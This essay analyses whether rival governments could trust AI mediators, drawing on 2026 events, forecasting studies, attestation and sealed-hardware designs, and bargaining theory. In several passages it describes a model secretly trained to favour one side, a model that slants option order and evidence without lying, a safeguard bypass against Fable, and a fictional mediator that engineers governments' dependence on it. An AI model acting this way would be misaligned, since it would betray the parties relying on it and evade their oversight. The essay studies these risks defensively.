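Forecasting is closer to diplomatic judgement. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known, and found that the models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Spiro cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical of human forecasters. The measure exaggerates the models' similarity, because each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Two forecasters who always answered "about 50 percent" would have almost perfectly correlated errors, whatever their reasons. Still, all three models tended to overestimate the chance that an event would happen.

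Spiro also checked whether human forecasts on the website Metaculus had drifted towards the models' errors after ChatGPT appeared, and found no clear sign of it. The test would have missed a small effect, and Metaculus attracts unusually skilled forecasters. Still, the result matters because a shared flaw in AI advisers harms a government only if its officials follow the advice.

None of these studies involved a negotiation, and a shared mistake is different from a shared loyalty. If an American company secretly trained its model to favour Washington, there would be no reason for a Chinese company's model to have the same bias, and comparing the two might well expose it. Using different suppliers is therefore a better defence against planted loyalties than against accidental errors. An accidental slant, such as one from English-language news that every company trains on, could easily appear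 in all their models.

### A supplier under one rival's law

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use. It also gave a few partners Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, for defensive cybersecurity work. Three days later, the US government informed the company by letter that the Commerce Department was using export controls, the laws on transferring sensitive technology, to bar all foreign nationals from both models, including those on Anthropic's own staff. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order took effect at once and the company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

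The letter did not explain the security concern in detail. It followed a report that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and used the model to find software weaknesses. Anthropic replied that weaker models could find the same ones. On 26 June the government let the company restore Mythos to more than 100 American companies and agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable was available worldwide again the next day. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that the European Union was offered Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation and lost it within days.

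Washington and Tehran signed their memorandum on 17 June, during this gap. If they had been relying on either model to mediate, they would have lost their mediator five days earlier on Washington's orders. Human intermediaries can also drop out, as Qatar did while Iranian missiles were falling on it, but Washington could not have dismissed Pakistan's team by letter.

The order had nothing to do with diplomacy, and Anthropic's older models stayed available throughout. The parties could have switched to one of those, but they would have had a different mediator and would have had to repeat much of their testing. The government also still has the power it used to issue the order. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called the order an unprecedented use of export law because it applied to people who merely use a model. Conner's *The Many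 Open Questions* (2026), published on the legal site Lawfare, describes what has developed since as a de facto licensing system. The government has not published the system's rules, and one open question is whether they prevent companies from sharing models with foreign governments. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, according to Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress.

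The terms of Fable's return may worry a rival of the United States more than its withdrawal did. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5 to ensure alignment across the US Government", according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). Lutnick presumably meant security, but the phrase would be unlikely to reassure an Iranian official. Anthropic had worked with the government to train a new filter that sends blocked requests to an older model and tells the user so. The change concerned hacking, but it meant the system that returned in July differed slightly from the one users had tried in June. Anthropic also promised the government early access to its most powerful new models and their safeguards.

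Confidentiality is another difficulty. Anthropic requires customers to let it keep their data from Fable for 30 days so that it can investigate misuse. If a party told a mediator running on Fable the least it would accept, an American company would hold that information for a month, and American authorities could try to obtain it.

A Chinese supplier would put Washington in the same position. A company from a third country would suit both sides better, but the Center for American Progress lists only American and Chinese companies as developers of the most advanced models. In a dispute between, say, two South American states, an American supplier might be neutral enough.

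### Who checks the model for loyalty?

The Foundation for American Innovation argues that a supplier's home government is in a poor position to vouch for it. The Foundation is discussing the American government's own use of AI, and it worries about a model trained to advance one actor's interests whenever it gets the chance. Such a model could do this without lying, through the order in which it lists options for an official and the facts it selects when asked for evidence. A small bias in these choices could matter a great deal if offices across the government relied on the same few models.

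American agencies have strong reason to check a model for loyalty to its supplier or a foreign power, but much less reason to check it for loyalty to the executive branch, to which all the official testers belong. That branch also awards contracts to the companies, including four that the Pentagon signed in 2025, each worth up to $200 million. It controls export licences for chips and enforces competition law. The foundation argues that no official would have to ask for a biased model, because companies that depend on a regulator learn to guess what it wants. An agency with enough access to check a model also has a chance to shape it.

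The foundation's remedy is an evaluator that answers to Congress, possibly within the Government Accountability Office. That might satisfy an American senator, but China's foreign ministry would regard Congress as part of the other side. The argument is therefore stronger for mediation than for the foundation's own subject. However, it rests on there being the means and motive to build in such a loyalty, and the foundation gives no example of a company that has done so in a model on sale.

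### Higher threshold or weaker assurance

Opacity, manipulation and the lack of a career give a party grounds to trust an AI mediator less, but they do not show that the job itself calls for more trust. Manipulation lowers p, the probability of faithful service, without changing the threshold that p must reach. The lack of a career removes one reason to think p is high. Opacity mainly makes it harder to be sure that the mediator will serve faithfully, because a betrayal does the same harm whether or not anyone can read the model's weights. It raises the threshold only where it delays discovery and so increases the harm, as with a leak that runs for years.

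Scale raises the threshold if failures compound, or if a government's own advisers share the mediator's blind spots and so fail to limit the damage. Dependence on a supplier raises L for a state whose secrets might reach its opponent and lowers that state's estimate of p, but the supplier's home state has little to fear. The case for demanding more trust is therefore strongest for a country that is negotiating with the supplier's own government and already uses the same few models at home, and fairly weak for two neighbours with a single dispute over fishing.

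### What a contract can and cannot fix

A defender of AI mediation can reply that the parties could insist on a separate copy of the model with fixed weights, used for only one task in one dispute, with its records deleted afterwards. The American Arbitration Association already confines its AI arbitrator to a narrow class of construction cases. This arrangement would lower L considerably, because the copy would have access to the secrets of only one negotiation and could not pass them to the copies advising governments.

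A thousand confined copies of an AI mediator would still have the same weights and share any loyalty that training had instilled, so their errors would not be independent.

A contract also binds the supplier but not its government. On the evening of 12 June, the order cut off Anthropic's customers all over the world. Suppliers have also faced penalties for trying to restrict Washington's own use of their models. The Defense Department labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let it use the models for surveillance or autonomous warfare, according to Bove, and the two were still in court in July. Chatham House reports that a directive of 5 June told agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their technology. A supplier that promised Iran it would keep American agencies out of its talks would risk the same penalties.

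The parties might ask a neutral state to run the model on its own machines, much as the United States and Iran left their money at the Bank of England. A letter to the supplier would then not be enough to stop the talks. But export controls could prevent the supplier from handing over the model's weights. The neutral state also could not easily tell whether the model favoured one side, which is harder to check than how much money a bank holds.

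## The case that an AI mediator needs less trust

People who think an AI mediator could need less trust than a person mostly point to things governments can do with software but not with an envoy. Governments can test an AI mediator on thousands of invented disputes, run two side by side, erase what it was told and, with the right hardware, check which program is answering them. Proponents argue that a party would therefore lose less from a betrayal, or would know more before taking the risk. They rarely claim that the AI would be more loyal.

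### The proposals

*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), a survey of ways AI could harm whole societies, sketches an early version of AI mediation as a game with an AI assistant called Medi. Bob holds the controller of a video game but does not know its goal. Alice knows the goal but cannot play. She can write to Bob herself or send a message Medi suggests. The team's score is Bob's score minus a penalty for what Alice writes herself, so Medi does well by learning to convey what she means. In a second version, both players have goals of their own, and Medi can send them a joint message that becomes a contract if both accept it. Medi has little power over either player, because each can refuse.

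In Forethought's design, each party has an AI delegate that learns what its side wants, negotiates through a neutral system run by a trusted third party, and comes back with a proposal. For higher stakes, Forethought suggests cryptographic security and code that everyone can read. Since each delegate openly works for one side, only the system between them has to be neutral.

Forethought's automated adjudicator is closer to an arbitrator. The parties first confirm that it has interpreted their agreement correctly. If a dispute follows, it interviews both sides, gathers records, simulates a debate between reasonable viewpoints and explains its decision, which could release money from escrow automatically. A party could pay a small fee for a deeper automated review, or more for human auditors and eventually a court, and audits of a sample of cases would check the system's reliability. Appeals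 reduce the risk to the parties because a later review can overturn a bad decision. But Forethought acknowledges that the full version needs a level of neutrality that nobody can achieve today, and that current systems cannot handle conflicting digital evidence about real events. Rival states may also have no court that both would accept.

The most ambitious proposal comes from Thomas Friedman, a New York Times columnist, and Craig Mundie, a former head of research and strategy at Microsoft. In *The one danger that should unite the US and China* (2025), Friedman proposes that the two countries put a "trust adjudicator" inside every AI system they build together. The adjudicator would check each action in advance against each nation's laws and, where no law applied, against common moral principles such as honesty. Mundie and some colleagues tried to teach a model such principles using 200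 fables from two countries, a small experiment that Mundie called promising. Three working groups, on technology, law and diplomacy, would settle the details, much as American and Soviet negotiators did for nuclear weapons.

The adjudicator would referee what machines do rather than carry proposals between governments, so it is not an AI mediator. It raises the same difficulty, though, because Washington and Beijing would both depend on one judge. Friedman and Mundie argue that only AI is fast enough to regulate AI, but they don't explain how Beijing would check that the adjudicator was fair.

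### Rehearsals and replays

A party could start by testing the system, and *Security awareness in LLM agents* (Bottazzi and Park, 2026) shows how detailed such a test could be. In the study, an AI agent tried to sell an invention to a buyer's agent without giving too much away. The prompt told the agent either that it was running on an ordinary machine or that it was inside sealed hardware that nothing could leave. In some runs the agent could also request a proof of the seal, which the researchers had set to pass or fail. They tested ten models on ten inventions under four conditions, repeating each combination five times, for a total of 2,000 runs. Another model scored each reply from 0 (nothing disclosed) to 1 (everything disclosed).

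The average disclosure score was 0.30 with no protection and 0.45 when the prompt only claimed protection, so the agents partly believed a statement they could not check. A failed proof cut the score to 0.09, and all ten models became more guarded. Three of the ten also disclosed less after a valid proof, which should have made them more open, and GPT-4o's disclosure fell by 71 percent. A government would want to discover this kind of behavior in rehearsals before the talks. It could not learn as much about a human envoy this way, because the envoy would remember the earlier rehearsals.

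Testing can make a party more confident in an AI mediator, but it doesn't reduce the harm a betrayal would do. The party still has to trust that the system at the talks is the one that was tested, and that it behaves the same way when the stakes are real.

A party can get similar evidence afterwards by replaying the model's work. If Tehran suspects that a summary weakened its offer, it can submit the same text again and compare the results, then repeat the test with the countries' names swapped. An exact replay needs the same weights and instructions, a record of the random numbers the model used to choose its words, and closely matched hardware. Otherwise, a different answer could mean tampering or chance. Replay mainly improves assurance, but it also reduces exposure if a party finds the distortion before it signs. Each party can safely replay only its own part, because a full replay would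 require the other side's secrets.

### Signed instructions

Two governments could also agree on exactly what the system may do. In *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference*, Google researchers Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025) use the old puzzle of two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer without revealing their wealth. The millionaires agree on a model, a prompt asking which number is larger, and rules that each input must be a whole number and the answer must be either "first" or "second". Cryptography can solve this puzzle without a third party, but it cannot yet handle large, unstructured problems such as comparing two negotiating briefs. According to Shumailov and colleagues, the arrangement requires a weaker kind of trust, because the parties rely on the model's limits rather than on someone's honesty.

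*Auditor in a box* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a working prototype. Both parties sign a plan that lists the inputs, every prompt and step of computation, and the permitted outputs. If the only permitted output is yes or no, a run can reveal only that answer, whatever the system computes. A party that the system wrongly flags can submit further evidence under the same signed rules. A public log records failed appeals, so others can see repeated attempts to fool the system.

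Signed instructions give the parties more assurance, and limiting outputs reduces how much the system can disclose. Both suit a monitor, which might only need to report whether a set of shipping records includes a banned component. The number of questions still matters, because seven yes-or-no answers are enough to work out, to the nearest percent, the smallest share of a river a state would accept. A mediator has to write whole proposals, which can reveal much more.

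The parties must still trust the model to follow the plan as they understand it. The prototype uses a model with public weights so that both sides can inspect it, but this also lets each side test inputs on its own copy until it finds one that misleads the model.

### Two systems instead of one

Suppose each side uses its own system to judge a proposed deal, and they go ahead only if both systems approve. Each system has a 10 percent chance of being corrupt. If the two chances are independent, both are corrupt in 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 percent, of cases. If the systems share every flaw, the figure stays at 10 percent. For cases in between, with a correlation of r, it is:

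0.01 + 0.09 × r

If corruption overlapped as much as errors did among three leading models in a study by Hossain and colleagues, r would be 0.56 and the result would be about 6 percent.

Adding a second independent system can greatly affect a party's decision. Suppose a party gains 10 from a sound deal and loses 90 from a corrupt one, and each system has a 10 percent chance of being corrupt. With one system, the expected value is 9 minus 9, or zero. With two, both are honest 81 percent of the time, which adds 8.1, and both are corrupt 1 percent of the time, which subtracts 0.9. If the corrupt system blocks the deal in the other 18 percent of cases, the expected value is 7.2, though the parties lose almost a fifth of the sound deals.

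A reader of *Auditor in a box* suggested a panel of five models from companies in five countries, which would release information only by majority vote. If each model independently had a 10 percent chance of being corrupt, three or more would be corrupt about 0.9 percent of the time. That is about as safe as requiring two systems to agree, but a single corrupt model could not block a deal.

If two copies of the same model receive the same inputs under the same settings, their outputs should match, so a difference suggests that someone has tampered with one of the machines running them. The comparison cannot reveal a flaw in the weights, because both copies have it. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper on monitoring AI computing between rivals, similarly proposes repeating computations on several different trusted computers.

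Comparison mainly gives both sides more assurance, and requiring agreement makes a harmful deal less likely. But if each government ran the whole mediator on its own machine, it would also have the other's confidential terms. The method therefore works best on material both sides already have, such as a draft treaty or satellite images. To use it on secrets, they would need a machine that neither side could open.

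### A mediator that forgets

A human mediator who hears a state's minimum terms still knows them if the talks fail. *NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) addresses the same problem in business. Its example is John Harrison, an English clockmaker whose marine chronometer let sailors work out their longitude. Once Harrison had revealed the design, officials had little reason to pay for it, and he waited about forty years for the full reward. In the paper's model, AI agents for an inventor and an investor meet inside sealed hardware. The hardware releases the invention and the payment if the agents agree, and otherwise deletes everything, so the investor learns nothing about the invention.

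Two states dividing a river could each tell an AI mediator the smallest share they would accept, and have it delete that information after the talks. Deletion reduces what a party could lose from betrayal, sometimes by a lot. If a party would gain 10 from success and lose 90 from betrayal, it needs a 0.9 probability of success to break even. If 80 of that 90 came from what the mediator could reveal after the talks, reliable deletion would lower the threshold to 0.5. Stephenson and colleagues also cap what the buyer's agent may spend, which limits the loss from an error. A state could similarly forbid its agent to concede more than a fixed share of the water.

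The parties must trust that nobody copied the secret before the machine erased it. Stephenson and colleagues calculate when that is reasonable if several hardware companies each hold part of the secret. Suppose k companies must collude to read it, each risks detection with probability d, and each pays a penalty C if the plot comes to light. A secret worth V is safe if each company's expected share of the proceeds is no more than its expected penalty:

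V ≤ k × C × (1 − (1 − d)^k) / (1 − d)^k

With one company and an even chance of detection, the secret can be worth no more than the penalty, but with three companies it can be worth 21 times the penalty. These figures are less reassuring for governments, because a state's negotiating limits may be worth more than any fine, and a company acting on its own government's orders might not expect to be fined.

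Deletion also removes the evidence a party would need to replay a suspicious session, and AI agents may not take advantage of deletion. When Bottazzi and Park offered AI players of the board game Diplomacy a deleting channel, the players sent fewer messages and formed fewer and weaker alliances than before. The researchers suspect the players did not recognise that deletion protected them.

### Proof of which program ran

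These precautions give little protection if the supplier can secretly run different software. Remote attestation lets hardware prove which software it is running. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps. The manufacturer builds a secret number into each chip and publishes a certificate that lets anyone recognise the chip's signature. As the machine starts, it computes a hash (a short fingerprint that changes if the software does) of each layer of software. The chip signs these hashes together with a fresh number from the user, so nobody can pass off an old report as new. The user compares the hashes with those of the agreed software and sends secrets only if the hashes match. The chip also encrypts its working memory so that the machine's owner cannot read it.

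Trask and colleagues used this to test Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on confidential safety questions. Google and the outside evaluators approved the code before it ran, and the sealed environment shut down afterwards. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) report in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that the test kept the weights hidden from the evaluators and the questions hidden from Google. Rivals would want a similar arrangement from a supplier, since it would let them use a closed model without showing the company their negotiating positions.

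The pilot still required considerable trust in Google. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), the evaluators could not inspect all the code, outsiders could not reproduce individual builds of the operating system, and Google's own services signed and verified the attestation. Even if those problems were fixed, users would have to trust that the chipmaker and the cloud company were not colluding. Intel, AMD and Nvidia, whose chips these systems use, are all American, and a government that remembers Crypto AG might not accept relying on them in talks with Washington. Trask and colleagues point out that the chip's closed software is the same for every customer, which makes it hard to target one victim. But the rigged Crypto machines also served many customers. Forethought suggests exploring ways to show what code is running on a computer in the room with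 both parties, which would at least remove the need to trust a cloud company.

*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) extends attestation to the mediator's work. The hardware signs hashes of the weights, instructions, inputs and output, so a party can later show that a particular model gave a particular answer. A supplier could no longer secretly swap the model or its hidden instructions just before the talks. The hashes can also be kept after the machine deletes a submission, so a party that kept its own copy can still prove what it sent.

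Sealed hardware does not stop a model from revealing one side's secret in its reply to the other. Duddu and He trained their models to resist requests for such secrets and had a second model check each answer and rewrite any that leaked. They also padded every answer to a fixed length, because the time a model takes to write can reveal information. Leaks in their tests were negligible, but the models were small and the researchers had marked the sensitive words in advance. A state's minimum terms are harder to mark, because a proposal can hint at them without using any particular word.

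Attestation mostly improves assurance, and the encryption reduces exposure to the supplier. Neither can show that the model is neutral, because a signature proves only which model ran, and that model could be biased.

### Checking a deal and finding one

If a party can judge the terms of a deal itself, it does not have to trust how the mediator found them. Twenty open issues with two possible outcomes each produce more than a million packages. A foreign ministry could not assess them all, but it could spend a week on one. An untrusted system can therefore search the packages, and the party's own experts can check the one it proposes. This greatly lowers L, because the party can reject any package that is worse than no deal.

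The check does not guarantee the party a fair share. Suppose a state would accept as little as 40 percent of a river's water, and its rival would let it have up to 55. A mediator that favours the rival can propose 41. The state's experts will correctly report that 41 is better than no deal, and the state will lose 14 percentage points without knowing they were available.

If the state asks for more, the mediator may reply that the rival will not raise its offer or would rather fight. The state cannot check either claim against the text of the deal. An attested auditor could confirm what is in a rival's files, but a government's resolve may not be recorded there, and leaders may not know it themselves until a crisis. For claims like these, the state needs about as much trust in an AI mediator as in a human one.

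Some terms are also hard to judge in advance. Critch and Russell warn that Medi might close a deal by proposing terms that help Alice and hurt Bob in a way Bob cannot recognise. They compare this to a bet, which both people like only because they disagree about what will happen. A ban on a weapon that one side wrongly thinks is useless would work the same way. But if Medi avoids all such proposals, Bob may walk away, because the fairer deals look worse to him.

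Another of their examples is a fictional mediation company whose software learns to maximise its own use. It settles small disputes in ways that satisfy the officials involved, but gradually makes the agreements between their governments so complex that the governments cannot manage foreign affairs without it. Each agreement might pass a check on its own, so someone would also have to review the combined effect of the agreements.

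### The limit on honest reporting

Even a perfect mediator has to work with what the parties tell it, and they have reasons to lie. Suppose one state holds an island it values at $30 million, and another would pay up to $70 million. If the mediator splits the difference, the price is $50 million. If the first state claims the island is worth $50 million to it, the price rises to $60 million. But if the buyer would pay only $45 million, the same lie prevents a deal that would have helped both.

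Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) proved in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* that no procedure can fully solve this problem. *Truthful Bilateral Trade is Impossible even with Fixed Prices* (Segal-Halevi and Hassidim, 2017) lists four properties that no procedure can combine: both sides take part willingly, no outsider has to add money, neither side gains by lying, and every worthwhile deal goes through. According to *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, this is because each side must earn enough from honesty to give up bluffing, and the gains from the deal are too small to pay them both.

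The loss can be moderate. In a standard example, each side's value for the island is equally likely to be any amount from 0 to $100 million. The best procedure that keeps both sides honest completes a sale only if the buyer values the island at least $25 million more than the holder does. This misses about 44 percent of the worthwhile deals but only 16 percent of the total gain, because the missed deals are the least valuable ones.

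The theorem assumes that the two valuations are independent and that neither side knows beforehand whether a worthwhile deal exists. It doesn't apply if both sides are certain that some known set of terms is better for them than war. A rich third state could also overcome the limit by paying both sides to be honest. Otherwise, the limit applies to human and AI mediators alike, and even a mediator that a party trusts completely may be passing on the rival's bluff.

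A fixed price would remove the reason to lie, because each side could only accept or refuse. *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* (McAfee, 2007) shows that a fixed price can preserve at least half the possible gains if the seller's median cost is below the buyer's median value. However, Segal-Halevi and Hassidim prove that the impossibility returns, even at fixed prices, when there are several goods or several units of one good. Most peace agreements involve several goods, since they settle borders, prisoners and sanctions together.

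## The view that trust stays with the people running the talks

Many mediators expect a person to keep running the talks and to use AI as a tool, so they would not accept that rivals have to choose between a human and an AI. The parties would go on trusting a person, and the precautions they already take with human intermediaries would still work.

The main reason for this view is that mediation depends on personal contact as well as on the terms of a deal. Dialogue Action's *AI & Peacebuilding* (2025), which drew on round tables with mediators, officials and technology companies in Britain and at Stanford University, argues that people in an armed conflict rarely decide by simply comparing what they would gain and lose. At some moments, how the two sides make each other feel matters more than the terms. A tool that hurried them towards good terms could therefore do harm by cutting short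 the slow personal contact through which enemies learn to deal with each other. *AI in peacebuilding and mediation* (2025), from the peace foundation CMI, goes further and holds that machines cannot replicate the trust that mediation needs.

Both groups rely on practitioners' experience rather than tests. Mediators have an interest in believing that software can't do their job, but they have also seen far more negotiations than the people who build it.

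Atalan and colleagues reach a similar view by looking at the daily work of mediation teams, which are often small, short of time and without secure tools for analysis. Participants in their workshop felt most pressure from the number of actors in a modern conflict and from scattered information. Their main worries about AI were trust, confidentiality and misrepresentation. Atalan and colleagues recommend starting with a narrow pilot of a tool for simulating scenarios. A team could use it to prepare for a session without passing any of its output to the parties.

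An earlier academic version of the position is more critical of mediators. *When Mediators Need Machines (and Vice Versa)* (Hirblinger, 2022) draws on conversations with staff of mediation organisations in 2020. It criticises both "machine hubris", the belief that AI could one day make peace by itself, and "human hubris", the belief that peacemaking is an old craft for eminent people, in which machines hardly matter. Hirblinger illustrates this craft with a wood-panelled room in Geneva where diplomats reportedly negotiated parts of the Iran nuclear deal after all non-essential equipment had been removed to prevent leaks.

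Hirblinger argued that mediators get much of their influence from giving each side information that reduces its uncertainty. Conflicts now produce more data than people can read, so mediators need machines to keep that role. But they can't rely on machines alone, because every conflict is different and much of what matters in one is hard to measure. When a mediator depends on processed data, the machines and other people also influence what everyone knows. If Hirblinger is right, some of the parties' trust has already moved away from the mediator, whether or not they have noticed.

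One of Dialogue Action's own proposals is an AI tool that would draw on the experience of past peace efforts and could support conversations with the parties and between them. Parties who talked to the tool would have to trust it as well as the mediator.

### How good the advice is

A mediator who uses AI as an adviser needs the advice to be sound. The Institute for Integrated Transitions (IFIT), which works on conflict resolution, has tested the quality of AI advice twice. Freeman and Bussemaker (2025), in *AI on the Frontline*, asked six models for advice on three situations from Syria, Sudan and Mexico. Two teams of five IFIT researchers scored the answers on ten dimensions, based on professional principles such as finding out the facts before advising and disclosing risks. IFIT's *AI Conflict Resolution Advice Has Improved but is Still Failing* (2026) repeated the test a year later with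 the same scenarios and the latest versions of the six products.

| Model | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 24.8 | 47.0 | +22.2 |
| Claude | 22.3 | 42.0 | +19.7 |
| Grok | 32.1 | 41.5 | +9.4 |
| DeepSeek | 20.7 | 31.6 | +10.9 |
| Gemini | 37.8 | 30.6 | −7.2 |
| Mistral | 23.3 | 30.2 | +6.9 |
| Average, as IFIT gives it | 26.7 | 37.1 | +10.4 |

The pass mark was 50 out of 100, and no model reached it in either year. IFIT's *Improving AI Conflict Resolution Capacities*, a smaller follow-up to the first test, explains the scoring. On each of the ten dimensions, a "strong yes" earns 10 points, a "yes" earns 5, a "no" earns 0 and a "strong no" loses 5. A model that earned a "yes" on all ten would therefore just pass.

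Gemini fell from first place in 2025 to fifth in 2026, so a mediator who used the 2025 ranking to pick a model for 2026 would have chosen badly. Some of the change may be due to chance, because each model was tested on only three scenarios.

The scores probably understate what a well-prepared team could get. The dataset for IFIT's *AI on the Frontline* (2025) describes the models as free-access. In IFIT's follow-up, *Simple Upgrades to LLM Prompts Could Mitigate AI’s Main Weaknesses* (2025), the researchers added a paragraph to the prompt telling the models to follow basic conflict resolution practices before giving advice. They report that this reduced the main faults, though not enough to make the advice reliable. A foreign ministry could easily write such a paragraph. IFIT is more worried about local peacemakers, who increasingly ask these models for advice and may not know that they need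 to add one.

IFIT's tests measure competence and cannot show whether a model is loyal. A model could ask the right questions, warn of every risk and still recommend the ceasefire line that suits one army. A model that does badly on the tests could still be impartial. Coleman's p, the probability of faithful service, depends on both competence and loyalty. If a party puts the chance of competent service at 0.7 and the chance of loyalty at 0.9, and the two are independent, p is 0.63, and perfect competence would raise it only to 0.9.

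### Advisers for one side

Negotiators can also use AI for their own side, where nobody expects it to be neutral. Kirill Dmitriev, President Putin's special representative for investment and economic cooperation with foreign countries, described this to journalists at a conference in Moscow on 27 November 2026. *ИИ помогает готовиться к международным переговорам, заявил Дмитриев* (2026), from the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ, reports him saying that one can load material into a model, ask what an agreement would look like, and then ask how to make it reflect the Russian position more fully and with better arguments. He added that people must always check the results.

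The Ukrainian outlet 24 Канал's *Перемовник Путіна Дмитрієв заявив, що радиться із ШІ щодо мирної угоди* (2026) reported that Dmitriev was using AI in this way on drafts of a peace deal with Ukraine. ПРАЙМ quotes vaguer remarks, which describe what a negotiator can do. Dmitriev did not name a model.

Unlike a shared mediator, such an adviser is supposed to favour Russia, and Ukraine does not have to rely on it. The main danger is that the supplier might learn what Russia's negotiators are planning. Dmitriev recommended Russian models for the work, which would keep the drafts away from foreign companies. Two days earlier, he had quoted the American model Grok on Russia's energy resources, according to Life.ru's *Дмитриев допустил использование российских нейросетей на переговорах* (2026). That did no harm because the subject was public, but a Russian official who put a draft peace agreement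 into Grok would be showing it to a company in a country that is also taking part in the talks.

An AI model advising one side can still make a human mediator's job harder. If it reworks a draft to argue that side's case, the draft may look more balanced than it is. If the mediator then asks another model to merge the two sides' drafts, the final text may draw too heavily on the better-argued one.

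### What passes through the mediator

Trust stays with the mediator only to the extent that the mediator catches the model's mistakes. Suppose a party considers a mediator 95 percent likely to be honest and capable, and one in five of the model's drafts contains a flaw that would seriously hurt the party. If the mediator catches three in four of these flaws, 5 percent of drafts still reach the parties with one, and the chance of faithful service is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90. If the mediator is hurried and catches only one in four, 15 percent of drafts reach the parties flawed, and the chance falls to 0.95 × 0.85, or about 0.81.

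A party with a threshold of 0.9 should accept a mediator who works carefully and refuse the same mediator, using the same software, if that mediator is hurried. The party may have known the mediator for twenty years and still not know how thoroughly the team checks its tools.

Some of the jobs that practitioners consider safest are also the hardest to check. A draft treaty is short, and the mediator and both governments will read every word. But to find out what a summary of 5,000 messages and field reports leaves out, someone would have to read the originals, and the team used AI because it had no time to do that. A slanted summary could lead an honest mediator to mistakenly tell one side that the other will never give up a certain town.

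Confidentiality is a separate problem, because even careful checking of a model's output does not protect the information put into it. When a mediator enters a party's private terms into a commercial model, the party is exposed to the model's supplier as well as to the mediator. It may have agreed to a Swiss mediator without knowing that an American company would handle its secrets.

### Do people defer to machine advice?

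How many mistakes a mediator catches depends partly on how readily people accept a machine's output. Automation bias is researchers' term for relying on a system more than its reliability justifies. The opposite, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a system's advice despite evidence for using it.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports a survey experiment with 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had to identify aircraft in a national security scenario and could change their answers after advice from a human or an AI. The researchers varied how much testing and training they said the adviser had received.

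People who knew least about AI were slightly averse to it. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew most. The results also depended on the difficulty of the task, people's general trust in AI, and how competent the adviser sounded. A mediator who has taken a short course and used a chatbot for a few months could be in the group that relies on AI too much.

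The experiment tested aircraft identification, which is quite different from mediation. It is a quick task with a right answer, and Horowitz and Kahn chose it partly because junior military staff do it. A senior mediator judging a draft has more time and more relevant experience. Horowitz and Kahn also expected people who were confident in their own ability to be less likely to follow advice. If they are right, a confident, experienced mediator would reject more bad advice but also more good advice.

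The study is also from 2023, when chatbots were new to most people. Many officials will have moved along the curve since then, some into its riskiest part. Spiro's more recent check of Metaculus forecasters found no clear drift towards the models' errors, which is mildly reassuring. But Metaculus scores their predictions, so they soon learn when they were wrong, while a mediator may never find out that a summary was slanted.

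Having a person in charge does not guarantee real oversight. Horowitz and Kahn describe two accidents in 2003 in which failures in Patriot missiles' automated tracking and identification systems contributed to three deaths. People were operating the missiles, but their organisation normally left the automated settings on.

### The practitioners' reply

CMI lists over-reliance on AI among the main dangers and wants mediators to verify what a model produces, learn how it works and tell people how they have used it. Disclosure lets a party object to a tool or a supplier before revealing anything. Atalan and colleagues recommend training, operating rules and tests designed for mediation. Even Dmitriev, whose model would serve Russia, wants people to make the decisions, according to Life.ru.

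Unlike software on its own, a human mediator can ask a delegation what it meant, notice that an answer has caused offence, and refuse to pass on a draft that seems wrong. With a human in charge, the parties also know whom to blame, which gives the mediator a reason to be careful.

The weak point of this view is the time that checking takes. Mediators turn to AI because they have too much to read, and proper checking would use up part of the time they save. They can reduce that time by checking a sample. If a tool misrepresents 5 percent of the messages it summarises, a team that compares 59 randomly chosen messages with the summary has about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one error. Sampling works for errors spread across many messages, but if the tool distorts a single crucial message out of 5,000, the same sample has only about a 1 percent chance of including it.

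The parties can also check summaries of their own submissions, as they do in the American Arbitration Association's construction cases. A government would notice a missing condition in its own offer faster than any mediator. A mediator who carries messages could show the sender the exact wording before passing it on. This takes a little time but doesn't require the sender to know anything about how the model works.

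## What makes a mediator believable: interests, reputation or a fixed procedure

A sender can check that a mediator has passed on its message word for word. The receiving government still has to decide whether to believe the mediator's own judgements, especially a warning that its rival would rather fight than accept the terms on offer. It might believe the warning because of the mediator's interests, because the mediator would lose future work if it lied, or because the mediator follows a procedure that both sides know.

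### Why a peacemaker has reason to exaggerate

The best-known argument about a mediator's interests comes from the political scientist Andrew Kydd. His paper *Which Side Are You On?* (2002) describes a state that is content with what it holds and must decide how much to concede to a rival. The state doesn't know the rival's resolve, or willingness to endure a war. The mediator has some evidence about that resolve, which may be wrong, and can report it truthfully or lie.

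In a simplified version, a state holds territory worth 10. If it makes a concession, it keeps 3 and avoids war. If it stands firm, it keeps all 10 unless the rival attacks, in which case it loses the territory and a further 10 from the war. The mediator's evidence is equally likely to point to a 10 percent or a 50 percent chance of attack. Standing firm is worth 8 on average at the lower risk and nothing at the higher one, so the state would like to concede only when the risk is high. Without advice, it faces an average risk of 30 percent. Standing firm is then worth 4, which is more than the 3 it would keep by conceding, so it stands firm.

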